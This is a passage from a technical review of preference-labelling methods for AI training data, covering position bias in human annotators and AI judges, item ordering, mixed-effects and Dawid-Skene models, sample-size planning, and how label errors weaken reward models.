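The order of the clips also affected how much a model gained from context. When Jaiswal and colleagues gave a model the four preceding clips along with the current one, its error in predicting excitement fell by 10.5% with labels collected in the original order and by 4.4% with labels collected in random order. Its error in predicting positivity fell by about 8% with either set of labels.

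Projects that label chatbot conversations face the same choice, because a reply such as "Yes, go ahead" may be safe or dangerous depending on the question. They can shuffle the conversations but keep the turns within each one in order, much as Jaiswal and colleagues did with their monologues.

### Measuring position bias with swapped pairs

The position of a response within a comparison needs its own term. In the Bradley-Terry model, this can be a number g added to the difference between the two scores:

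P(first response wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_first − r_second + g)))

A positive g favours the first response and a negative g favours the second. If the two responses are equally good and g is 0.5, the first is chosen 62% of the time. If the first is better by 3, the same g only raises its chance from 95% to 97%. Position therefore matters most when the responses are close in quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI judges.

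Estimating g takes swapped duplicates, because with only one order the first response may win often simply by being better. Suppose response A wins 70% of comparisons when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log odds are 0.85 and 0.41. Half their difference is g, 0.22, and their average is the score difference, 0.63. Without any position effect, A would win 65% of the time.

When two responses swap positions, the direction in which choices reverse is a better measure of position bias than the share that reverse, because people also reverse some choices when the order hasn't changed. Someone who guesses will choose whichever response comes first in both orders 25% of the time, and whichever comes second in both orders 25% of the time. Position bias makes one of these patterns more common than the other.

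### Position bias in people

A preference for one position is hard to interpret without swapped pairs. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Later responses may make a stronger impression, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Separate helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response, by 39.3% to 33.9%, but annotators gave them with both responses in view, so the ratings don't rule out either explanation. Position bias would explain why most of the difference in preferences came from "slightly better" judgments, but so would a small difference in quality. The preference for response B in MultiPref is much larger and equally hard to explain from the totals alone.

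*PerSo* (2026), a test of how well language models understand persuasion, warns against reading its human annotators' choices as position bias, because the correct answer came second in most of the examples they saw.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) used a better design. It compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages, placed each model first and second equally often, and repeated 10% of the pairs with the responses swapped, which gave roughly 2,000 duplicates. People reached the same verdict on over 90% of the duplicates on average, and their votes did not particularly favour either position. Because the placement was balanced, stronger models could not have hidden or created a position preference by appearing more often on one side.

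The 90% figure probably overstates how consistent people would be on ordinary preference data. Watts and colleagues took the majority vote of three annotators for each pair, which hides individual reversals. The models ranged from GPT-4o to some that wrote poorly in these languages, so many pairs must have been easy. Each language also had only 20 prompts, so the same responses appeared in many pairs and annotators could have come to recognise them. GPT-4 was also over 90% consistent on the same duplicates, although Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found position biases of 25% to 75% in GPT-4 and Claude.

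Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, reported that people favoured the same position in both orders on 20% of pairs, compared with 32% for Vicuna, an older open-weight model. For people, they gave only the higher of the two rates, for the first or the second position. Random guessing would produce about 25% for each position, so the 20% could come from inattention as easily as from position bias.

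Together, these studies suggest that people's average lean towards one position is small. None of them gives a good estimate of g for close pairs, where it would do the most damage.

### Position bias in AI judges

AI judges can be much more sensitive to position. Jha gave the three open-weight judges their samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons in both orders, and they reversed their choice on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items. A judge that guessed at random would reverse on 50%. The two Qwen judges had rates of 44.6% and 24.5%, so a developer cannot assume that related models are equally sensitive to position.

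These figures can't be compared directly with the 90% consistency in *PARIKSHA* to show that people are several times more reliable, because Jha's judges faced different pairs and each judged alone. When people repeated their own comparisons after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they reversed 32% of them, a higher rate than that of two of Jha's three judges. The causes may differ, however. A person may reverse a choice because of a slip or a change of mind. A language model that runs without randomness should give the same answer to the same text, so a reversal after a swap comes from the new order.

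Other studies also found large differences between judges:

| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) | Position decided between 8% and 84% of items in 27 runs, with a median of 40% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) | The first response won 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini |
| *PerSo* | Twelve of 15 models chose the first option 45% to 58% of the time, and three preferred the second |
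| *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) | Agreement with people rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the response people preferred moved from first to second |

Some judges favor the first response and others favor the second, so a fixed correction for favoring the first would make some of them worse. The preference can also vary between runs of the same model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that GPT-3.5 chose the first of two film summaries 11% of the time in one run and 49% in a second run on the same day.

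In the last row of the table, every preferred response was moved to second place, which raises the score of a judge that tends to choose the second response. The 69.3% therefore does not mean that the judge had become better at recognising good responses.

### What random positions fix

Suppose a developer always shows the new model's response second, and annotators favor the second response as much as they may have in HelpSteer2-Preference. The new model would then win about 53% of the comparisons that have a winner, even if it were no better than the old one. With 2,000 such comparisons, the margin of error is about two points, so the result would look like a real improvement. Randomizing the order prevents this by giving each model the favored position about half the time.

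Random positions do not remove the bias from individual labels. If two responses are equally good and g is 1, whichever is shown first wins 73% of the time. Randomisation makes each response win 50% overall, but many of the labels still record little more than which response came first. Two annotators then agree 61% of the time if they see the same order and 39% of the time if they see opposite orders. Agreement may therefore fall when a project switches from a fixed order to random positions, even though its results become fairer.

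The remaining noise also makes differences look smaller. If A's true score is 1 point higher than B's, A should win 73% of comparisons. With g at 1, A wins 88% when shown first and 50% when shown second, for an average of 69%. A reward model that ignores position would learn a difference of 0.80 instead of 1. If the project recorded which response came first, it can include g in the model and recover the full difference.

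Having an AI judge compare every pair in both orders is inexpensive. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) did this for 500 items, using 1,000 calls to the judge. It counted a win only if the judge chose the same response both times, and a tie otherwise. This rule prevents wins caused by position alone, but a judge that changes its choice with the order on 44.6% of items would leave almost half of them without a winner. Many of those ties would come from the judge's weakness rather than the similarity of the responses.

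Showing human annotators each pair in both orders doubles the cost and lets them remember their first answer. It usually makes more sense to show half the annotators one order and half the other. If the order is randomized independently for each of three annotators, all three will see the same order on about a quarter of the pairs. Using four annotators, with two assigned to each order, avoids this.

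### Random and balanced orders of items

Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order of items for each annotator. An item then follows a good response for one person and a poor one for another, so the effect of the previous item becomes noise that shrinks as more people label the item. Separate orders also solve the main problem in the tweet study. Across 15 random orders of 50 tweets, a tweet's average place would typically be within about four places of the middle. Given the slope that Beck and colleagues found for offensive language, this would change the tweet's rate of offensive-language labels by about a third of a point, compared with a difference of 4.5 points between the first and last places in a fixed order.

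Counterbalancing can do this more exactly. If half the annotators work through a list forwards and half backwards, every item has the same average position and any steady drift cancels out. A slump in the middle of the session would not cancel, because the middle items come in the middle in both orders. Each item would also keep the same two neighbours, so a separate random order for each annotator is better when contrast between neighbouring items is a concern.

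Breaks may reduce fatigue, but the studies of item order described here did not test them. A project could assign breaks at random times and compare accuracy on items with known labels just before and just after each break. An annotator's standards can also shift during a break, as may have happened between the second annotator's two batches in the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues. Repeating a few earlier items at the start of each session would show whether the annotator's standards had shifted.

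### The conflict with active learning

Random order conflicts with active learning, in which a model chooses the items for people to label next. The model often selects the items for which its predictions are least certain, because labels for those items should improve it the most. The selection changes as the model improves, so an annotator may label very different items in their tenth hour than in their first. If agreement falls, researchers can't tell whether the annotators were tired or the items had become harder.

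The model may also select many similar items in a row. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites earlier research in which giving the same label repeatedly made fatigue, distraction and frustration more likely. When an item that needs a different label appears, the annotator is more likely to mislabel it without thinking, and that item may be one of the most useful in the batch.

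Beck and colleagues recommend random order until researchers better understand what causes order effects. A project that needs active learning could have the model select a few hundred items at a time and then shuffle each batch separately for each annotator. This breaks up runs of similar items, but later batches may still be harder than earlier ones. Adding some randomly chosen items to every batch would provide a stable comparison. If annotators also become stricter or less accurate on those items, the model's selection cannot fully explain the change.

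## Separating the sources of variation by experiment and model

In an ordinary labelling project, several things change at once. Experts may join in the same month that the team redesigns the interface and the model starts selecting harder items. If agreement then falls, nobody can tell which change was responsible. To separate the effects, researchers must vary the annotators, the interface and the presentation order independently, and record each.

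### One study with two pools and two screens

Suppose a team wants to know whether pharmacists judge health advice differently from crowd workers, and whether displaying the number of sources each response cites changes anyone's choice. One study can answer both questions:

1. The team chooses 300 pairs of responses in which one response cites more sources than the other. On 60 pairs the researchers can verify which response is correct, and in half of those the correct one cites fewer sources.
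2. It recruits 60 crowd workers and 60 pharmacists and gives them the same instructions and training.
3. Each annotator labels 50 pairs in each of two sessions, a week apart. One screen is plain and the other displays source counts. Within each pool, the team randomly assigns 15 people to each of four sequences: plain then plain, plain then counts, counts then plain, and counts then counts.
4. Software shuffles the pairs separately for every annotator and decides at random which response appears first.
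5. In the second session, 20 of the 50 pairs are hidden repeats from the first. The software swaps the responses on half of them.

The study produces 12,000 labels, an average of 40 per pair and 10 for each combination of pool and screen.

Existing projects use parts of this design. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways to place advertisements in chatbot responses, gave each of its 12 annotators the response pairs in a shuffled order, with the same advertised product never appearing twice in a row. It also randomized the left-right order of the responses.

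In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts judged paintings, and each saw 10 images and 30 pairs a second time as hidden repeats after a minimum gap. But every expert finished all the individual ratings before starting the comparisons, so any difference between the results of the two formats could be due to practice or familiarity with the paintings rather than the format. Having half the experts start with the comparisons would have avoided this.

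### What each comparison identifies

In the health study, the researchers record whether an annotator chose the response with more sources, which gives every shift a direction.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers and pharmacists, same pairs, plain screen | Difference between the pools |
| Plain screen and source counts, same pairs, same pool | Average effect of the counts |
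| Effect of the counts among crowd workers and among pharmacists | Whether one pool relies on the counts more |
| Same pair early in some annotators' sessions and late in others' | Change over a session |
| Same pair with the better-sourced response first and second | Position bias |
| Repeated pairs, annotators who kept the same screen | Self-consistency over a week |
| Repeated pairs, annotators who switched and annotators who did not | Extra changes caused by the new screen |
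| Pairs with verified answers | Whether a shift made the labels more accurate |

The annotators who keep the same screen may seem to add nothing to a study of screens, but they provide the self-consistency baseline.

The evidence about screens will be stronger than the evidence about expertise, because the team can randomly assign screens to annotators but not pharmaceutical training. Comparing the pharmacists with the other annotator pool shows what would happen if a project replaced one pool with the other. That is often what the project needs to know, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of pharmaceutical knowledge.

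### What missing records cost

Many data sets contain several labels per item but do not show which labels came from the same person. Without a persistent ID for each annotator, researchers cannot match repeated labels from the same annotator or tell whether ten unusual choices came from ten people or one.

Researchers who ignore which rater gave each rating will be too confident in their results. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two AI systems by resampling real ratings. One version tracked each rater across items, and the other drew raters separately for every item. With 5,000 safety ratings from the DICES data, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they tracked raters and 0.019 when they did not. The effect was larger in a set of toxicity ratings, where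 the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments. Keeping those batches together in the simulation raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

If the project does not store presentation order, the team cannot estimate or correct for position bias, or check whether annotators' behavior changed over the session. An analysis may also include order in its statistical models of AI judges' votes but omit it from its model of human votes, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) does for one data set.

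Missing records of which screen version each annotator saw are the hardest to work around. If a team redesigns the interface halfway through a project without keeping these records, a change in labels caused by the new layout will look like a change in the annotators' standards.

### A mixed-effects model of the labels

Comparing averages shows one effect at a time. A mixed-effects model estimates them together. It has fixed effects for conditions the researchers chose, such as the two screens, and random effects for items and people that stand for a larger population. For the health study, with P as the probability of choosing the response with more sources, the model could be

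log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × expert + b₂ × counts + b₃ × expert × counts + c × place + g × position + item + annotator + occasion + item-by-screen

Here "expert" is 1 for pharmacists and 0 for crowd workers, and "counts" is 1 for the screen that shows source counts and 0 for the plain screen. "Place" is how far into the session the pair appears. "Position" is 1 if the better-sourced response comes first and −1 if it comes second.

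The last four terms are random effects. The item term is how strongly annotators in general favour the better-sourced response in a given pair. The annotator term is one person's general tendency to favour such responses, and the occasion term is how much that tendency differs between the person's two sessions. The item-by-screen term is how much the effect of the source counts on a given pair differs from their usual effect.

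Suppose crowd workers choose the better-sourced response 50% of the time on the plain screen. If b₂ is 0.2, they choose it 55% of the time when they see the counts. If b₃ is −0.2, the counts have no effect on pharmacists.

The main result for each random effect is its variance. An annotator variance of 0.38, for example, means a standard deviation of 0.62, so an annotator one standard deviation above average would choose the better-sourced response in an evenly balanced pair 65% of the time. The model has no separate term for slips in single choices because the logistic formula already gives them a fixed variance of about 3.29 on the same scale.

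Maurer and colleagues recommend random effects even for less subjective tasks, because some annotators start from a different level. Their models allow for different starting levels but not for different reactions to the same feature of a text, though people can differ in both. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well a few emojis captured the emotion of a sentence. Each additional emoji raised one annotator's rating by 0.33 points on a five-point scale but hardly changed another's. In the health study, adding an annotator-by-screen term to the model would account for some people relying on the source counts more than others.

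### Error against consensus and against self-review

Chew and colleagues fitted models of this kind to VariErr, a data set of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later, they reviewed the pooled answers and explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

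Chew and colleagues defined an error in two ways, with very different results:

| Source of variance | Label departs from the consensus | Annotator later rejects own label |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Annotators | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| Trials | 0.05 | Not in the model |

A typical label had about an 18% chance of being an error under the consensus definition. That chance rose to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average. Under the self-review definition, the typical chance was 7%. It ranged from 2% for an annotator one standard deviation less error-prone than average to 21% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone, and the item made almost no difference.

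Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement on this task mostly reflects stable differences between people, so developers may do better to keep the spread of labels than to reduce it to a consensus. But another of their models suggests a simpler explanation for the variance of 1.41. That model covers all the reviews, in which each annotator accepted or rejected labels written by any of the four. The variance was 1.16 between reviewers and 0.02 between label writers. Some annotators were therefore much stricter reviewers than others, but who had written a label made little difference to whether it was accepted. A strict reviewer will also reject more of their own labels, so the variance of 1.41 may reflect differences in strictness more than differences in how the annotators first understood the sentences.

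The same model gives better evidence of shared interpretations. Some pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels more often than their general strictness would predict, with a variance of 0.23. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that a shared shortcut could also explain this pattern.

Four annotators are also very few for estimating how much annotators vary. Even if each person's tendency were known exactly, the 95% interval for a variance based on four people would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. For the estimate of 0.09, that is 0.03 to 1.25, so the data cannot rule out that annotators matter more than items, even by the consensus definition. The estimate for trials is probably even less reliable. The analysis has 3,814 observations of 1,907 labels, which suggests only two trials, and a trial term would show whether one trial had more errors overall, not how often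 individual annotators slipped.

### The size of each source in other tasks

Annotators account for more of the variation in some tasks than in others. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, each pair containing one story from a model trained to reason before answering. The paper fits 18 statistical models, one for each combination of three pairings of AI systems and six questions. Annotator variance was larger than the variance between story pairs in 12 of them, and the median was 0.38 for annotators and 0.28 for story pairs. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 37%. Each statistical model uses only 140 judgments, so the medians are more informative than any single result.

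In HealthBench, by contrast, differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. This may be because people differ more in their taste in fiction than in judging whether a response meets a written criterion, but the studies also differ in their annotators, scales and statistical models.

In the emoji study, annotators accounted for 29.1% of the random variation, items for 7.3%, the combination of item and annotator for 22.9%, and the residual for 32.6%. Much of the variation between annotators came from how they used the scale, with the three people's ratings averaging 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. That difference would largely cancel in pairwise comparisons, but the annotators also disagreed about which of the eight AI models was best, and that disagreement would remain. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when Sadab and Sakhawat left out one annotator and last when they left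 out another.

### Whether items or task formats drive disagreement

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the annotators or the task format. Thirty-three graduate students labelled 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data in two formats. They rated the responses separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared them in pairs. Two students labelled each pair, the same two in both formats.

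Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, but the students disagreed about mostly different items in each. The correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2, and the overlap between the most disputed items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format and that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

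Two annotators per item are too few to support such a strong conclusion. Suppose 40% of the pairs were ambiguous in any format, and the two students had a one-in-four chance of a serious clash each time they labelled one of them. Then 10% of all pairs would produce a clash in each format, but only 2.5% would do so in both, giving an overlap of 0.25 even though the format had no effect. To rule this out, the students would have needed to repeat some items in the same format.

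A student's ratings and comparisons gave the same preference on 60% of pairs, while two different students using the same format agreed on 54% of pairs for ratings and 59% for comparisons. Changing the format therefore altered labels about as much as changing the person did, though some of the disagreement in both cases must have been ordinary inconsistency. Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared the students with language models used as annotators. The models agreed with one another more than people did, but matched human preferences only moderately well.

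### Why more annotators may not make a score reliable

Variance estimates can also help a project choose its next design. Psychologists developed generalizability theory for this purpose. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) explains its two stages in a study in which two people and seven AI models scored essays. A generalizability study estimates the variance components, or how much of the variation comes from each source. A decision study then uses them to predict how reliable the scores would be with, say, more raters or tasks.

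Suppose a project scores each response by averaging the ratings of n annotators, who all use the same screen. The variances in this example are invented. Real differences between responses have a variance of 0.50. Differences that appear only on this screen, because its layout flatters some responses, have a variance of 0.10. Everything that varies from one annotator's rating to the next adds 0.90. Reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences:

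reliability = 0.50 / (0.60 + 0.90/n)

Adding annotators reduces only the last term, so reliability cannot exceed 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. If half the annotators use a second screen whose effects are unrelated to the first one's, the 0.10 term falls to 0.05 and the limit rises to 0.91.

| Annotators per response | One screen | Two screens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
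| 30 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| No limit | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Ten annotators split between two screens would give slightly more reliable scores than twenty on one screen.

The emoji study had a similar limit, set by the number of annotators instead of screens. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that adding sentences could not raise the reliability of the models' ranking to 0.8, because the three annotators preferred different AI models. They would need 27 annotators to reach 0.8 with the existing 290 sentences.

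Even 27 annotators would probably be too few. The models' average scores varied less than expected from the annotators' conflicting tastes alone, so the standard estimate of the real variation between models is zero. If that estimate is right, no panel would be large enough. The usual analysis, which treats the three annotators as the only people of interest, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but Sadab and Sakhawat found none when they treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population.

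### Dawid-Skene and GLAD

Projects without reference labels can try to infer which annotators are reliable from how they agree with one another. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known method in 1979. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a tutorial, explains that the Dawid-Skene model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each answer for each true label. For example, an annotator might mark 95% of unsafe responses as unsafe, but also 30% of safe ones.

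The calculation alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the people, in steps that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the current guesses to estimate a confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to annotators who appear more reliable.
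4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Annotators' weights can differ greatly. If two labels are equally common, one annotator who is right 90% of the time slightly outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time and who all chose the other label.

The Dawid-Skene model works well when annotators behave as it assumes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 annotators who missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, including two who were usually wrong. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority voting 79.4%. In another simulation, without the two bad annotators and with errors equally likely for both labels, the advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points.

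GLAD, from 2009, adds the difficulty of each item. The probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of being right when β is 1, but only 55% when β is 0.1. An error on a hard item therefore counts less against the annotator.

Both methods can fail badly when most annotators share an error. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states Dawid-Skene's assumption that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose four crowd workers and an expert who is always right compare 100 pairs of responses. The workers are right on 80 pairs, but on the other 20 they all choose the worse response because it is longer. The majority vote is wrong on those 20 pairs, so Dawid-Skene's first estimates of accuracy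 are 100% for the workers and 80% for the expert. It then gives the workers even more weight and converges on the wrong labels. More workers with the same habit would only make the result look more certain. GLAD would not solve the problem either, because items on which nearly everyone agrees look easy.

A different failure occurs when annotators' reliability changes with the subject. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes two groups of workers who each know about one type of item and nothing about the other. On any item, the uninformed group's guesses tend to cancel out, so the informed group decides the majority vote. Dawid-Skene, which gives each worker a single confusion matrix for both types, does worse than majority voting.

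These methods also treat annotators who hold a defensible minority view as unreliable, because they assume one true label per item. Before using the weights, a project team could test them on items with known answers, including some where the team suspects most annotators share a bias.

### Checking one annotator against an expert

Expert checks avoid relying on the majority, but they need a large sample. *How Humans Help LLMs* considers how many of an annotator's preferences an expert must inspect to distinguish someone who judges every pair attentively from someone who guesses on 10% or 20% of them. Three of four preference data sets required about 100 to 500 checks to reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to a reasonable level. That is an optimistic lower bound because it assumes that the checker knows what share of people would prefer each response. The fourth needed fewer checks because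 its preferences were clearer.

An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week. Having an expert recheck several hundred of them would be so expensive that it would make as much sense to pay the expert to label the data instead.

Guessing is hard to detect because careful annotators disagree too. Suppose that for every pair 80% of careful annotators prefer the same response, and the expert chooses it with the same probability. A careful annotator would match the expert on 68% of pairs, and one who guessed on a fifth of the pairs would match on 64.4%. Telling these rates apart takes about 1,100 checks, with a 5% chance of passing the guesser and a 20% chance of failing the careful annotator.

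Hidden repeats can be more efficient. If careful annotators repeat 90% of their own choices, someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs would repeat 82%, and about 120 repeats would be enough to tell them apart at the same error rates. This depends on careful annotators being highly consistent. In one study described earlier, participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If careful annotators do no better than that, the two rates are again 68% and 64.4%, and hidden repeats have no advantage over comparison with the expert.

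### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose the team in the health study expects source counts to raise the share of choices for the better-sourced response from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 1,570 independent labels on each screen.

Researchers can underestimate this number if they use a formula for a single win rate. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives such a formula for testing whether people prefer one AI model to another:

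labels needed ≈ 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

Having a 90% chance of detecting a 55% win rate requires about 1,050 labels. Comparing two screens at the same power takes about 2,100 labels on each, because both rates are uncertain. Many studies use far fewer labels than this. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that a design common at a major language-processing conference, with three workers and 100 items, was underpowered for most differences smaller than a fifth of the rating scale.

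Labels from the same annotator are not independent, which raises the requirement further. The usual correction multiplies the number of labels by the design effect, which *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) used for groups of items about the same medical question:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For annotators, m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. With 50 labels per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so the team needs about 5,400 labels per screen, or 109 annotators. The median annotator variance in the short-story study corresponds to a higher correlation, about 0.08, which would raise the requirement to roughly 7,700 labels.

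Spreading the work over more people reduces the number of labels needed. If each annotator gave only 10 labels, the design effect would fall to 1.45 and the team would need about 2,280 labels per screen, but they would have to come from 228 people. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) also found in simulations that power dropped sharply with few annotators, even when the number of labels stayed the same.

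The team often needs fewer annotators if each one uses both screens, because a person's general preference for better-sourced responses then affects both screens equally and cancels out. If the counts influence everyone to the same degree, about 60 people who each label 25 pairs per screen would be enough, compared with 218 people in two separate groups. The team would have to vary which screen comes first, and it would need more people if the counts influence some annotators much more than others. This design can't be used to compare pharmacists with crowd workers, because nobody can belong to both pools.

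Researchers with a fixed budget must also choose between labeling more items and collecting more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once each gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible. The better choice seems to depend on what is being measured. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, metrics that compare the whole spread of opinion on the DICES safety data worked best with 40 to 100 ratings per item, while one rating per item was enough for accuracy on the toxicity data. Researchers who only want to rank models should usually label more items, while those who want to know how opinion divides on each response need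 many people to judge it.

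## What label errors do to reward models and evaluations

Random errors mostly weaken the preferences that a reward model learns. Errors that favour a feature such as length can teach the model the wrong ranking.

### How random flips shrink a preference

Suppose a share p of careful annotators prefer response A to response B, and slips then reverse a share e of the labels. The recorded votes for A consist of real votes for A that survived and votes for B that slips turned into votes for A:

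observed p = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If the true share of preferences for response A (p) is 0.80 and the flip rate (e) is 0.15, the observed share is 0.71. Response A still ranks higher, but its score lead in the Bradley-Terry model falls from 1.39 to 0.90. The order stays the same at any flip rate below 50%.

The lead shrinks more when the preference is strong. If 99% of people prefer A, the same 15% flip rate cuts the lead from 4.60 to 1.68. The lead can't exceed 1.73 however strong the preference is, because 15% of labels will go to the other response even when everyone agrees.

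Random flips also make each label less informative. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed for a simplified class of models that the error bound of a noise-corrected method grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e). The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many:

| Flip rate | An 80% preference appears as | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
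|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 56% | 25 times |
| 45% | 53% | 100 times |

### How a bias reverses a preference

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and B is longer. If annotators skip the reading a quarter of the time and choose at random, A's share of the labels falls to 57.5%. If they instead choose the longer response whenever they skip the reading, A's share falls to 45% and B wins, even though they skip the reading just as often.

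Random positions prevent position bias from doing the same, but a project can't randomise length, because it belongs to the response.

Even a small bias can grow when a developer trains a language model against the reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which covers biases caused by annotators' state while labelling, gives the example of a preference probability that shifts from 0.50 to 0.53. This shift adds about 0.12 to the score of the favoured responses. The usual training objective includes a penalty of strength β that discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. The optimal model multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results. If β is 0.1, the extra 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured responses by 3.3. If they made up 20% of outputs before training and were otherwise no better or worse, they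 would make up 45% afterwards.

Models trained on human preferences show evidence of such growth. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research that found that longer responses are over-represented among chosen responses, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs that isolated superficial features, and the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The pairs were designed to expose such weaknesses, so the rate on ordinary pairs may well be lower.

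*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people sometimes ask for long answers, so penalising every long response to correct for length bias could remove useful content. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can push training towards another that the developer isn't measuring.

### Wu's experiments with swapped labels

Wu measured how much random label error a reward model can tolerate by training two models on HH-RLHF, a public set of preferences from Anthropic. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 50% of the 160,800 training pairs and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged.

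Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 points at 30% and 17.4 points at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The reward margin, which is the average score difference between the chosen and rejected test responses, fell much faster. Wu estimates that it halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

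Under the flip formula, label errors can halve the margin between two responses' scores without changing their order. The margin halves at a flip rate of about 25% for a nearly even preference and 15% for one that 95% of people share. Shrinking every margin by the same factor would not change which response scores highest, but it would matter in reinforcement learning. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty β, so the language model would learn less from the reward.

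Accuracy also doesn't reflect every change in ranking. With 10% of training labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, but most of the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Some of these differences would probably appear between two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points.

The models trained on swapped labels also relied more on length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the raw correlation fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation reached 0.39. A model cannot learn a preference for length from labels swapped half the time, so this tendency must come from the starting model or the training procedure.

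Wu then chose which 30% of labels to swap instead of picking them at random. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the signal in both models, while swapping them on the pairs with the largest margins left it mostly intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model after the small-margin swaps and 23% after the large-margin swaps.

This result is surprising because a label carries little information when people are evenly split on the pair, so reversing it should do little harm. One possible explanation is that a small margin marks pairs that are hard for the reward model even though people agree on them. Reversing all of those labels would train the model to make a consistent mistake. The experiment is worth repeating with pairs whose closeness has been measured by asking many people.

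Finally, Wu tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The test used 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected responses. Selection by the uncorrupted model raised this score by 0.335, while selection by the model trained with half the labels swapped produced effectively no gain.

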